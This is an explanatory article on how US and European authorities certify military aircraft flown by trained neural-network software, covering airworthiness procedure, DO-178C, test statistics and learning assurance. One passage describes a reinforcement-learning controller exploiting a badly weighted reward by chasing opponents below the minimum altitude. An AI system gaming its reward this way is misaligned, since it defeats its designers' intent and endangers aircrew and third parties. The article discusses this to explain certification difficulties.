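# Airworthiness certification and run-time assurance for AI-flown military aircraft

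## How a military aircraft is approved to fly

Airworthiness certification is how a government decides whether an aircraft is safe enough to fly. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes that decision for civil aircraft, and the armed services make it for their own. In both cases, engineers compare a design with a long list of written criteria and gather evidence on each one. An official then signs an approval for a specific configuration to fly within set limits. This method was developed for aircraft in which human engineers had specified in writing beforehand what every function should do.

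Some military aircraft are now flown by software trained on recorded data or in simulation. A prominent example is the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses as a test aircraft. No engineer wrote down how such software should respond to each situation, so inspectors lack the document they normally start from. A programme can try to find new ways to check the trained software itself, or it can use run-time assurance, in which a simpler component monitors the trained software in flight and overrides it when it is about to break a safety limit. Engineers can verify this component by ordinary means. Either way, the aircraft needs the same signed airworthiness approval as any other.

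### What airworthiness covers and what it leaves out

The Department of the Air Force's policy directive *Airworthiness* (2025) defines airworthiness as the capacity of a given configuration "to safely attain, sustain, and complete flight" within its approved limits of use. A configuration is a particular build of hardware and software, so an aircraft with a new version of its flight software is, strictly, a new configuration. The limits might include a maximum speed, a minimum altitude or a particular test range. The directive applies to the whole air system, including the vehicle, ground control station, communications and weapons. The US Air Force's *Airworthiness Process Overview and Terminology* (2021) lists the people whose safety is at stake as aircrew, ground crew, passengers and third parties.

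Airworthiness is judged separately from combat effectiveness. A fighter can be safe to fly but ineffective in combat, or the reverse. Operational testers judge effectiveness in trials that normally come after the airworthiness approval. Another official is responsible for cyber security and authorises the aircraft's information systems to operate. Airworthiness and cyber security overlap where an intruder could reach the flight controls, but a design can be approved for one and fail the other.

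Airworthiness approval covers only some of the questions about a weapon. Airworthiness engineers assess whether a missile leaves its rail without striking the wing. Military lawyers decide whether the missile is a lawful weapon, and commanders decide, under rules of engagement, whether anyone may fire it on a given day.

These boundaries considerably reduce what an airworthiness engineer has to assess in trained software. An agent (trained software that chooses manoeuvres to carry out a task, such as a simulated dogfight) can be approved to fly without proof that its tactics are good. The engineer's concern is whether any manoeuvre it might choose could overstress the airframe, put the aircraft out of control, or fly it into the ground or another aircraft. The distinction between tactics and safety is not always clear, since a steep dive to shake off an opponent is both a tactic and a hazard.

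### The Air Force process, step by step

The fullest public account of the US procedure is the airworthiness instruction of June 2022, DAFI 62-601, as amended by memorandum (Department of the Air Force, 2024). The service has since replaced it with an edition dated 30 June 2025 (Air Force Test Center, 2025), so details of timing and delegation may have changed. The policy directive of April 2025 keeps the main structure, with an assessment and an approval before first flight and an engineering office independent of the programme it judges.

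The programme manager runs the office that buys or modifies the aircraft, and that office's chief engineer assembles the technical case. The technical airworthiness authority, who is the director of engineering at the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center in Ohio, judges the case and issues the approval. The commander of Air Force Materiel Command, who holds the title of Air Force Airworthiness Authority, oversees the system and mediates disputes between commands.

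| Step (2022 instruction) | Who prepares it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness plan | Chief engineer | Technical airworthiness authority |
| Certification basis | Chief engineer | Technical airworthiness authority |
| Compliance report | Chief engineer | Technical airworthiness authority, considering an Airworthiness Board's recommendation |
| Risk acceptance | Programme manager | An official whose seniority rises with the risk |
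| Airworthiness approval | Programme manager, who supplies proof of risk acceptance | Technical airworthiness authority |
| Certificate for each individual aircraft | Programme office | Programme manager |

The airworthiness plan comes before the contract because the programme manager has to write the data requirements into the contract. In the plan, the chief engineer describes the system and its intended use, lists the approvals it will need and explains where the evidence will come from. For trained software, the data requirements would also need to cover training records and simulator data, because an office that forgets to ask for them may later have no right to see them.

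#### The certification basis

The certification basis is the agreed list of criteria, standards and methods of compliance for one design. Chief engineers draw it from a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516, which covers crewed and uncrewed fixed-wing and rotary-wing aircraft. The Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* states that the handbook is for guidance only and cannot be cited as a requirement. Its criteria apply to a programme when the technical authority approves a certification basis drawn from them.

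*Fundamentals of USAF Airworthiness Process*, a set of Air Force training slides by Mueller, explains the three parts of an entry by analogy with the high jump. The criterion is that the athlete must clear the bar without knocking it off, and this is not negotiable. The standard is the height of the bar, which may differ between a fighter and a tanker as it does between age groups. The method of compliance is the kind of proof the judges will accept, which could be a measured jump, an unmeasured one, or documents showing that the athlete has cleared this height before.

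Edition C of the handbook arranges its criteria in seventeen sections, from systems engineering, structures and propulsion to armament, passenger safety and materials. Trained flight software falls under several of these sections, including 6 (flight technology), 14 (system safety) and 15 (computer systems and software). Criteria 14.3.3 and 15.2.3 bear directly on the use of a monitor.

Which edition of MIL-HDBK-516 applies depends on the contract. The Department of Defense (2014) issued edition C in December of that year. The Air Force has since amended it through change notices, the ninth in November 2024. The US Air Force's *Change Notices for MIL-HDBK-516* (2015) requires chief engineers to apply the approved notices together with the main text. Edition D came out on 29 May 2026, according to *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (lesliehenry1, 2026), a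 short item on the website of the consultancy Dayton Aerospace. This is weak evidence for an official publication date, and EverySpec, a public index of US military standards, still listed C as the newest edition in late June.

Dayton Aerospace's *Preparing for MIL-HDBK-516D* (2025) predicted that existing contracts would stay with revision C and new ones would adopt revision D, with no blending of the two. If so, revision C still applies to aircraft already under contract. According to the 2026 account, revision D drops the separate criterion statement, and each entry consists of a standard and a method of compliance. Engineers must finish some of the compliance checks before flight testing, while others can wait until operations or operational testing. Dayton Aerospace also expected specific, measurable outcomes to replace most of the language about development processes. That could help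 the makers of trained software, who can produce measured results far more easily than a conventional development history, but only where someone can specify what to measure.

#### The compliance report and unmet criteria

Once the design exists, the chief engineer writes a compliance report. For every criterion in the certification basis, the report includes a piece of evidence and a competent engineer's statement of whether that evidence shows compliance. Subject-matter experts working for the technical authority then review the report and make their own findings. In Mueller's summary, the programme office "shows" compliance and the technical authority "finds" it. The separation matters because the technical authority, at least formally, is not bound by the programme office's schedule.

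An aircraft can be approved to fly even if its design fails a criterion. An unmet criterion indicates a possible hazard, which the programme manager must either eliminate or get the right official to accept. Suppose the standard for an uncrewed aircraft requires ten minutes of emergency battery power for the flight computer, and the battery lasts six. The chief engineer reports the shortfall and identifies the hazard, which is a loss of control when the battery runs out after a generator failure. Engineers estimate how likely that is and how bad it would be. They might propose a restriction, such as keeping the aircraft within five minutes of a landing site, and then estimate the risk again with the restriction in place.

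Someone must accept any risk that remains. In Mueller's chart, the programme manager accepts low and medium risks, the programme executive officer accepts serious ones, and the service's acquisition executive accepts high ones. The technical authority helps assess serious and high risks but does not accept them for the programme. In an April 2024 memorandum, the Air Force reduced the number of these decisions for its major programmes. The acquisition chain now accepts the risks inherent in a design once, before first flight, and test commanders manage the risks of the test campaign under their own rules. The stated aim was to let testing proceed without delay so that the design could mature.

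#### Type certificates and flight releases

The US Air Force's *Airworthiness Approvals* (2022) describes two forms of approval. One is the military type certificate, which is for a design that substantially complies with its certification basis. A remaining serious or high risk is evidence that the design does not substantially comply, but the technical authority may still issue the certificate at its discretion. The certificate fixes the configuration and the service life, and a programme should have it before dedicated operational testing or first operational use.

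A military flight release covers a design that has not met the standard for a type certificate. It carries restrictions and expires on a set date or after an event such as the end of a test programme. Developmental testing always requires a release, even when the basic aircraft has held a type certificate for years. An old, well-understood airframe with an experimental controller therefore flies on a release, which typically limits it to approved test plans, pilot familiarisation and ferry flights. A special release is available when nobody has established compliance for the whole system and there is a compelling military need. If a new serious risk comes to light, the technical authority may also withdraw a type certificate and substitute a flight release until the programme has dealt with the risk.

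Both forms approve a design. The programme manager then issues a separate certificate for each aircraft, confirming that it matches the approved configuration and is in a condition to fly safely.

### Civil regulators and other military authorities

The FAA issues a similar type certificate when an applicant shows, and the agency finds, that a design meets federal regulations. But the FAA neither buys nor operates the airliners it certifies, whereas the Air Force commissions, tests and flies its aircraft and also decides whether they are safe. The policy directive therefore requires the airworthiness office to be "sufficiently independent of acquisition program and operational influence" to assess aircraft objectively. This is a weaker safeguard than a separate agency, because the officials on both sides ultimately answer to the same service.

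Civil and military systems also treat unmet requirements differently. A civil applicant that cannot meet a rule has to obtain an exemption or satisfy the FAA that another feature gives an equivalent level of safety. A military programme can instead have the risk accepted. The directive also lets commanders fly a mission, with prudent precautions, when a timely assessment is not feasible. There are good reasons for this freedom, because civil rules do not cover much of what a combat aircraft carries and wartime need can outweigh a known hazard. However, it also means that a learned controller could fly well before anyone had shown that it met every criterion.

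Britain has tried to separate the regulator more fully from the operator. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found the aircraft's safety case full of errors and recommended an independent regulator. The Ministry of Defence created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. The authority is part of the ministry, so it is not independent in the way the FAA is, but it is separate from the commands that operate the aircraft and the organisation that buys them.

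Elsewhere in Europe, national authorities share a set of model rules, the European Military Airworthiness Requirements (EMARs), which each country adopts through its own regulations. EMAR 21, which covers design and certification, follows the civil European rule of the same number. Australia's defence aviation safety regulator announced that the country had also aligned its military design rules with EMAR 21, except for operational suitability data (DASA, 2024). For technical criteria, the Europeans rely on the American handbook. *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2018), from the MAWA Forum of military airworthiness authorities, revised every criterion to match MIL-HDBK-516C. Italy also maintains its own document, the Ministero della Difesa's *Criteria for the Definition of the Airworthiness Requirements* (2025). The institutions differ considerably but ask for much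 the same kind of evidence, so a difficulty with trained software under the American criteria is likely to arise under the European ones too.

### Software that nobody wrote line by line

A learned controller is flight software whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by engineers. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in a list of measurements, such as airspeed, altitude, roll angle and the position of another aircraft, and passes them through layers. Each layer computes h = f(Wx + b), where x is the layer's input, W and b are weights, and f is a simple fixed function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer gives the commands, perhaps for pitch, roll, yaw and throttle. A small network with 20 inputs, two layers of 256 units and 4 outputs has 72,196 weights,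 and an engineer would learn almost nothing about what the aircraft will do by reading them.

Reinforcement learning is one way to set the network's weights, by having it fly a simulated aircraft. At each step t, the simulator supplies the current state, the network returns a command, and a scoring rule called the reward function gives a number r<sub>t</sub>. The training program then adjusts the weights to raise the expected value of r<sub>0</sub> + γr<sub>1</sub> + γ²r<sub>2</sub> + …, where γ is a constant slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count more than late ones. Over a very large number of simulated flights, commands that lead to high scores become more likely.

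Engineers specify the scoring rule, the simulator, the size of the network and the training method, but not the behaviour that results. If the rule awards ten points for each second spent behind an opponent and deducts only five for each second below the minimum altitude, the network may well learn to chase opponents below that altitude. This can happen without any malfunction, because the scoring rule did not capture what the engineers wanted.

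Whether a network stops learning before flight makes a large difference to its approval. Engineers fix the weights of a frozen network, load them onto the aircraft as a file and put that file under the same configuration control as any other software. A network that keeps learning changes its weights in service. Military approval applies to a configuration, and the Air Force's 2022 bulletin on approvals requires a new approval for any update to the documented configuration. On a plain reading, a network that learned in flight would no longer match its approved configuration after the first change to its weights. A programme could argue that the configuration is the learning rule itself, with limits on how far the weights may change. The assessment would then have to cover every set of weights the rule could produce, which is much harder than assessing one.

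A neural network with frozen weights is deterministic. It performs ordinary arithmetic, so the same inputs give the same outputs each time. If the network keeps a memory of earlier inputs, the same sequence of inputs gives the same sequence of outputs. The common objection that neural networks cannot be certified because they are non-deterministic is therefore wrong for frozen networks, though the misconception is understandable. During reinforcement learning, the network usually picks its commands partly at random to explore, but engineers can switch this off for flight. Some parallel processors add long lists of numbers in a varying order, and because computers round their results, the final digits can differ from run to run. Fixing the order of the additions removes this effect. Real flights also never repeat exactly, because the air and the sensor readings always differ slightly, but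 this is true for every autopilot.

The objection has some merit, because a deterministic function can still be very hard to predict. Two nearly identical situations may produce quite different commands, and a reviewer can't use requirements or readable code to find where these abrupt changes occur. Testing can't cover every case either. If each of 20 inputs could take just ten values, there would be 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, and a computer testing a million per second would need about three million years. Tests of a frozen network are repeatable, which is valuable, but a good result for one set of inputs is weak evidence about similar ones.

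Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library* lists an October 2022 advisory from the Air Force's airworthiness office, *Use of AI Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality*. The Air Force defines an advisory as a means of raising awareness of a technical issue. An advisory does not add criteria to any aircraft's certification basis.

For a conventional autopilot, an authority can trace a criterion in the certification basis to a written requirement, such as holding altitude within so many feet in turbulence of a given strength, and then to particular lines of code and the tests that exercise them. For a learned controller, most of that chain is missing. The authority can still require that the aircraft not hit the ground or exceed its structural limits, and can watch for both in testing. But it can't usefully check whether the software does what its designers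 specified, because they specified a scoring rule and a simulator rather than how the aircraft should behave. The authority could examine how the engineers trained the network, probe the finished network directly, or leave it largely unexamined and verify something else on the aircraft that keeps it within bounds. It must decide which of these checks, alone or together, would be enough to justify approval.

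## Why DO-178C does not fit learned flight software

For ordinary flight software, an authority can examine how engineers specified, wrote, reviewed and tested the program, as well as the finished program itself. Engineers call the resulting confidence design assurance, and the main civil standard for it is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, an American standards body, published this edition in December 2011. Holloway's NASA paper *Making the Implicit Explicit* reports that compliance with the previous edition had been the primary route to approval for airliner software for about two decades.

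Developers of a learned controller can follow some of DO-178C, but not its rule that each piece of the software must trace to a written requirement.

### From a hazard to a line of code

Before anyone writes software, safety engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out how each could fail and rate the worst effect. The severity of the failure determines the assurance level of the component that performs the function (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*). Software levels run from A to E, and each has a number of objectives that the developer must meet.

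| Worst effect of a failure | Software level | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | Every statement, every decision, and every condition within a decision |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | Every statement and every decision |
| Major | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | D | 26 | No set amount |
| No effect on safety | E | 0 | No set amount |

Suppose a fighter's wings can withstand 7 g, and a failure of the software that limits g could break them, so the software is Level A. Its developers begin with a high-level requirement that the software must never command more than 7 g. They refine this into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write code without more information. One might require the software to substitute the limit when the pilot requests more. Another might lower the limit to 5 g when the aircraft carries heavy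 bombs.

Testers then write tests from the requirements, not the code. They might request 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1 g, with and without bombs, and feed in a faulty sensor reading. Durand and colleagues describe the resulting record, which links each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check those lines and the test results. A reviewer can also trace any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it, to find code that no requirement calls for.

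Structural coverage analysis is a further check for such code, in which a tool records which parts ran during the tests. Suppose no test reached a branch that raises the limit to 9 g when a maintenance switch is on. The testers may have forgotten a test, or the engineers may have forgotten to write a requirement. The branch could also be leftover code that the programmers should delete, or a feature they deliberately disabled on this aircraft. The developer has to find out which and resolve it. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2020) sums up the aim of DO-178C as showing that software implements its requirements "and nothing else".

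Military programmes have some choice about whether to use DO-178C. A chief engineer can propose it as the method of compliance for software criteria in the certification basis, and military aircraft derived from airliners often come with DO-178C evidence already. Sarathy, Baruah and colleagues note in *Realizing the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that military authorities sometimes use other software standards, although many of the objectives and activities are the same. For example, the US Defense Department's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, rates software by how severe a hazard is and how much control the software has over it. For software with autonomous control over a potentially catastrophic hazard, the standard requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, then in-depth safety testing. Switching standards would therefore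 not make a learned controller easier to analyse, because its design and code contain no record of how engineers meant it to behave.

### Code that passes and weights that cannot

A learned controller consists of a file of weights and ordinary code that does the arithmetic. The code is easy to specify. For the small network described earlier, the code must apply the network's formula to the inputs and deliver the four commands within, say, ten milliseconds. Programmers can work from that description, and testers can compare the outputs with a reference calculation. Durand and colleagues accept that developers can build this software to DO-178C and the hardware it runs on to the companion standard, DO-254.

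Engineers often have to convert a trained network before it will run on an aircraft's computer, for instance by storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. The conversion can change the network's behaviour slightly. Testing the converted network against the original would show how much it changed, at least for the inputs tested.

DO-178C also covers data files that engineers load separately from the code, such as a table of engine limits. Someone must verify that the values in the file are correct, which for an engine limit means checking it against the manufacturer's specification. The small network's 72,196 weights have no such specification. Nobody can derive from the requirements that a particular weight should be 0.218 rather than 0.219, or tell from that weight alone what would go wrong if it were different.

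A developer could trace every weight to a requirement by writing one that says the weights must match the file from a particular training run. A reviewer could confirm the match, but this would only prove that nobody had altered the file since training, so a dangerous network would pass as easily as a safe one.

Durand and colleagues give several reasons why a more useful trace is not possible. Different inputs activate different subsets of the weights, so engineers cannot isolate the effect of any single weight. Engineers derive the constants in a conventional yaw controller from physics or requirements, whereas training derives the weights from example data. Any trace from a weight to a requirement would therefore have to pass through the data. In reinforcement learning, those data are simulated flights that the network generated during training, which adds another step to the trace.

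The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's civil regulator, and the company Daedalean found in their second joint report that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic" (quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, 2026). Engineers may be able to show that a network meets a requirement in 99.9% of test cases, but they can't identify the part of the network that makes it do so. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also argues that a fixed model may give different outputs for identical inputs, but a frozen flight controller does not, so the case against DO-178C has to rest on traceability.

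The requirements are a problem even before anyone trains a network. Sarathy and colleagues cite a 2019 report by the Forum for Aeronautical Software that listed the challenges of applying DO-178C to machine learning, including writing requirements specific enough to test. A high-level requirement could be that an agent must get behind its opponent without hitting the ground, but a low-level requirement would have to specify the right manoeuvre for each situation. If engineers could write that down, they would have little reason to train a network.

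### Full coverage of a faulty network

Structural coverage presents the opposite difficulty, because a network can pass it far too easily. Consider a toy network that helps an aircraft hold its altitude. Its only input, x, is how far the aircraft is below its target altitude in hundreds of feet, so x = 3 means 300 feet too low and x = −1 means 100 feet too high. Two units feed one output, which is a pitch command in degrees:

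h<sub>1</sub> = max(0, x)

h<sub>2</sub> = max(0, x − 1)

pitch = −5h<sub>1</sub> + 10h<sub>2</sub>

The requirement is that the network never commands the nose down when the aircraft is too low. Each max operation is a decision with two branches, since it returns either zero or its input.

A tester first tries x = −1. Both units return zero, and the pitch command is zero. The tester then tries x = 3. The units return 3 and 2, and the pitch command is −15 + 20 = 5 degrees nose up. Both results are acceptable, and the two tests have exercised both branches of both decisions. But at x = 1 the command is −5, so an aircraft 100 feet too low would pitch down. The network commands the nose down whenever the aircraft is less than 200 feet below its target.

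The stricter coverage for Level A would not help, because it concerns decisions that combine several conditions, such as "gear down and speed below 200 knots", and each decision here has only one. In practice the check would probably be even weaker, because programmers normally write max(0, x) once, inside a loop over the units. A single input then exercises both branches if it makes one unit positive and another negative, as almost any input will in a network with hundreds of units.

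Each combination of on and off units gives the network a different linear formula. The fault begins where h<sub>1</sub> is on and h<sub>2</sub> is off, a combination that neither test reached. It continues between 100 and 200 feet, where both units are on, as they were in the test at 300 feet. So even a tester who tried every combination once could miss part of the fault. Two layers of 256 units have 2<sup>512</sup> conceivable combinations, or about 10<sup>154</sup>. Many of them can never occur, since all the units depend on the same 20 inputs, but the number left can still be far too large to test.

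Structural coverage is more informative for ordinary code than for a neural network because programmers write each branch for a reason. The g limiter has a branch for heavy bombs because a requirement covers heavy bombs, so an untested branch probably indicates an oversight. A network's code has the same branches whether the network has learned to fly well or badly. Cofer concludes that developers can't rely on structural coverage to rule out unintended behaviour in a learned component, because nothing in its source code traces to design intent.

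### Counting flight hours instead

A programme might therefore treat the controller as a sealed box and fly it for long enough to measure how often it fails. Suppose it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of flying T hours without a failure is then e<sup>−λT</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

e<sup>−λT</sup> = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

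If the true failure rate were higher than 3/T, fewer than one in twenty test campaigns of length T would finish without a failure. After a failure-free campaign, 3/T is therefore the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

Civil regulators generally expect a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Showing this by the formula would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 100,000 years for a test fleet of 100 aircraft each flying 300 hours a year. A target of one failure per 100,000 hours requires about 300,000 failure-free hours, which the same fleet could fly in ten years. That is slow and expensive but possible, so the argument depends heavily on the target. A single failure during those flights would raise the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7 and the total required to roughly 470,000 hours.

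If 100,000 processors each ran a flight simulator at ten times real speed, they would complete 3 billion hours in about four months, but the bound would then apply to failures in simulated flight. If the simulator models the air near the stall incorrectly, all 3 billion hours contain the same error, and more hours would not expose it. Real test flights have a milder version of this problem, because the formula assumes that they resemble flights in service. That assumption is optimistic for an agent trained to fight, since a real opponent will look for situations in which the agent performs badly.

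*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023), a paper on certifying neural network controllers for military aircraft, gives a much larger figure. It says traditional verification would require "hundreds of billions of hours of testing". Its only source for this is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study of self-driving cars that counts miles, not hours.

Kalra and Paddock began with the same calculation as the one above. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate gives about 275 million failure-free miles. They calculated that estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the fleet was 20% safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, and showing that it was 5% safer would take 215 billion. The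 required distance is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the two death rates, so a gap one quarter as wide takes about sixteen times as many miles to detect. The increase here is slightly larger because a fleet that is 5% safer has a higher death rate than one that is 20% safer.

The larger estimate therefore comes from a comparison with human drivers and a change of unit. At the 25 miles per hour that Kalra and Paddock assumed, 215 billion miles would take 8.6 billion hours. This is still far too long to be a practical test plan, but it is much closer to 3 billion than to hundreds of billions. Rowanhill and colleagues conclude that testing alone can't assure a very low failure rate, and that conclusion doesn't depend on the higher figure. But the higher figure would badly overstate the difficulty for a military programme with a less demanding target.

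#### Why a new version restarts the count

Failure-free flight hours are evidence about the software version that flew them. With ordinary software, an engineer can sometimes show that a correction to one module leaves the others untouched, and argue that some of the earlier evidence still holds. Retraining a network typically changes nearly all its weights. The new version may be better on average and still fail in a situation that the old one handled well. If the 100-aircraft fleet received a new version every six months, each version would accumulate 15,000 hours. Even with no failures, the programme could claim only that the failure rate was below one per 5,000 hours.

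One possible remedy is to measure how quickly the software improves from version to version and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), using data from an earlier experiment. One program's probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 after testers removed one bug to 0.0008 after they removed six. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. The later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

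Starting again from zero may be too strict. A researcher who has revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, that later methods can account for changes to the vehicle and for confidence held before the test. But strong claims remain hard to prove, and the result depends heavily on how much prior confidence was justified. For ordinary flight software, much of that confidence comes from design assurance, which a learned controller lacks.

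### Is ordinary software any different?

No software has ever met the statistical standard, including the conventional programs Butler and Finelli were writing about. They calculated that if a system has a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure, and testers with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly found that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Meeting every Level A objective in DO-178C does not entitle a developer to claim any particular failure rate.

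Nobody flew 3 billion hours to approve an autopilot, so it would be unreasonable to reject a neural network only because it lacks those hours. But the authority that approved the autopilot had other evidence. The autopilot's engineers had written down what each part should do, reviewers had compared the code with that description, and testers had looked for code that served no stated purpose. These steps don't measure a failure rate, but they give people many chances to notice a mistake before flight. With a learned controller, people lose most of these chances, so approval has to rely more on testing, which could not provide enough evidence on its own even for ordinary software.

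It is less clear how much the older evidence is worth. DO-178C leaves largely unstated how meeting its objectives makes software safe, and Holloway set out to reconstruct the argument. Without knowing which objectives matter most, it is hard to judge how much it matters that a network misses some of them. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least some cases, but that standards are unlikely to require it because it isn't practical in every case. A developer who only follows the standard may therefore miss opportunities to reduce risk. For a learned controller with a modest reliability target, measured performance could be more useful evidence than some of the paperwork it replaces.

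### Meeting the objectives by other means

Applicants may also use methods other than DO-178C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls its approach, which relies on DO-178C, "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) lets an applicant propose an alternative if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and the agency approves it. Military authorities have at least as much freedom, since they can agree to a different method of compliance in the certification basis. A learned controller is therefore not legally barred because it doesn't fit DO-178C, but the applicant must still show equivalence without the traceability on which the usual case depends. The FAA and EASA are still developing guidance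 for machine learning, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports, so applicants have few settled precedents.

Learned flight software may conflict with only a few military airworthiness criteria. Rowanhill and colleagues reviewed the criteria relevant to autonomous control in sections 14 and 15 of MIL-HDBK-516C, which cover system safety and software, and found only two that a complex neural network controller would struggle to meet by the handbook's own methods. Criterion 14.3.3 concerns whether software contributes to hazards, and criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan to verify all the system's functions. For both, they judged complete verification of the network's control function to be impractical. They did not have time to analyse other important sections, including section 6 on flight technology, so there may be more. The two they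 found are also central to whether the aircraft is safe, so a programme could hardly treat them as minor exceptions.

Learned software is easier to certify at the lower levels. Level D has 26 objectives and requires neither structural coverage nor low-level requirements that trace to code, and a network can't usefully satisfy either. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues on this basis that low-criticality learned software can meet the existing objectives. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel examined a network that detects and identifies airport runway signs, and found several aspects of machine learning incompatible with existing design assurance standards. However, an error in such a system matters much less when the network only gives a crew extra information.

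A network that flies a fighter at low altitude would not normally qualify for Level D, because its failure could destroy the aircraft. But the level depends on how a failure affects the whole aircraft, and engineers can change that effect through the design. If a separate monitor reliably catches dangerous commands before the aircraft acts on them, the learned controller might qualify for a lower level. The monitor would then need the higher level, but its developers could write down what it must do and trace every line of its code to those requirements.

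## Certifying the learned component itself

Even at a lower assurance level, developers would have to show that a learned controller does its job. One view is that they can do so directly if regulators rewrite the objectives to suit trained software. EASA proposed this approach, called "learning assurance", in a 2021 paper, as Aviation Today (2021) reported. Reviewers would examine the data, the training and the finished model instead of tracing weights to requirements. EASA thought the hardest part would be guaranteeing that a model trained on samples performs adequately on unseen operational data.

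Supporters of this approach argue that a controlled training process and good measurements can together justify enough confidence for approval.

### From operating conditions to a deployed network

The process starts with the operational design domain, a precise description of the conditions the learned component should handle. For an agent that fights one opponent at a time, the domain might include altitudes of 10,000 to 30,000 feet, speeds of 250 to 600 knots, no external weapons, and errors of up to 50 feet in the opponent's measured position. Engineers first describe the conditions for the whole system, then derive a more detailed domain for the learned component.

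mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's latest draft guidance, reports that the agency calls these descriptions a "proxy" for traceability. A reviewer can't trace a nose-down command to a requirement, but can check whether the network gave it under conditions that the developers had declared and tested.

This check depends on the quality of the description. Dividing six quantities into ten bands each gives a million combinations. A data set could include every altitude band and every speed band but no fast flight at low altitude. Someone also has to decide which combinations are physically impossible. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives developers only limited guidance on translating assumptions about the whole system into a domain for the learned component and then for each network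 inside it.

The developers next set requirements for the data. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that its proposed rules would require training, validation and test data sets that accurately represent the operating conditions and are independent of one another. Developers use validation data to make choices during development, such as when to stop training, and keep the test data for the end. If a team trains 50 networks and picks the one with the best test score, some of that score is luck, and the team needs fresh data to measure that network's performance fairly.

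Reinforcement learning has no fixed data set to inspect, so the equivalent requirements would have to cover the simulator, the starting positions, the simulated opponents and the reward function. Engineers would also need to record the training software, its settings and the random numbers it used, so that another team could repeat the run and investigate any differences.

#### Measuring generalisation

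Generalisation is how well a network performs on cases outside its training data. Suppose engineers test a frozen network in n new situations, and it fails in a fraction q of them. If the situations are independent and come from the same distribution as those in service, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far q is likely to be from the true failure rate p:

P(|q − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e<sup>−2nε²</sup>

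Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives n = ln(40)/(2ε²). A simulator can supply the roughly 18,400 situations needed to measure the failure rate to within one percentage point, or the roughly 1.8 million needed to measure it to within a tenth of a point.

The two assumptions are harder to satisfy. Ten seconds of flight recorded 50 times a second gives 500 inputs, but they are nearly identical and amount to roughly one situation. The test situations must also occur in about the same proportions as in service. An operational design domain lists which conditions may occur but not necessarily how often, so a network could fail rarely in testing and much more often on a deployment where difficult conditions are common.

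Engineers then repeat the tests on the network in the form that will run on the aircraft, and add small sensor errors to see whether its commands change sharply. EASA's proposal would require organisations to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records once the network is in service. A check on the network's inputs can also show that the aircraft has left the operational design domain. Outside that domain, the network's commands may still be safe, but the test results give little reason to expect this.

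### What the civil guidance covers

Regulators have not yet turned this process into a settled route to approval. EASA has developed it mainly through non-binding concept papers. The second, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024), covers systems that assist people or act under their oversight. EASA released a draft third issue on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

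The draft may also make some approvals easier. According to mefby, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic. A network with full control of a fighter probably wouldn't qualify.

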